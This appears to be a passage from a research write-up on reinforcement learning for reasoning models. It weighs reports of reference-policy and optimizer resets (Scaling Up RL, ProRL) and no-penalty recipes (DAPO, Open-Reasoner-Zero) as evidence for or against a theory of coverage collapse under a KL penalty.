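Developers used resets before this theory existed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run in which scores on Codeforces programming problems suddenly fell. In other cases, improvement stalled while the KL divergence from the reference rose sharply. The developers reset the reference policy and the optimizer state, and they report that this restored stability and allowed further improvement.

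This agrees with the prediction that resets can restart progress, but it is weak evidence for coverage collapse. Resetting the optimizer might have helped by itself, and an unstable run differs from the smooth, slow plateau in the theorem. A direct test would reset only the reference and track how often the policy solves problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

ProRL is a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers found that the KL penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates, so they reset the reference periodically. This supports the claim that the penalty can hold the policy back, as in the example where a fixed reference with beta = 1 stops at 27%, but it doesn't show that the best responses had become rare.

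Other recipes also train reasoning models successfully without resets. Huang and colleagues cite DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which clip importance weights but omit the KL penalty. The lower bound also covers training without a penalty, so these successes suggest that severe coverage collapse isn't inevitable on the tasks developers use in practice.
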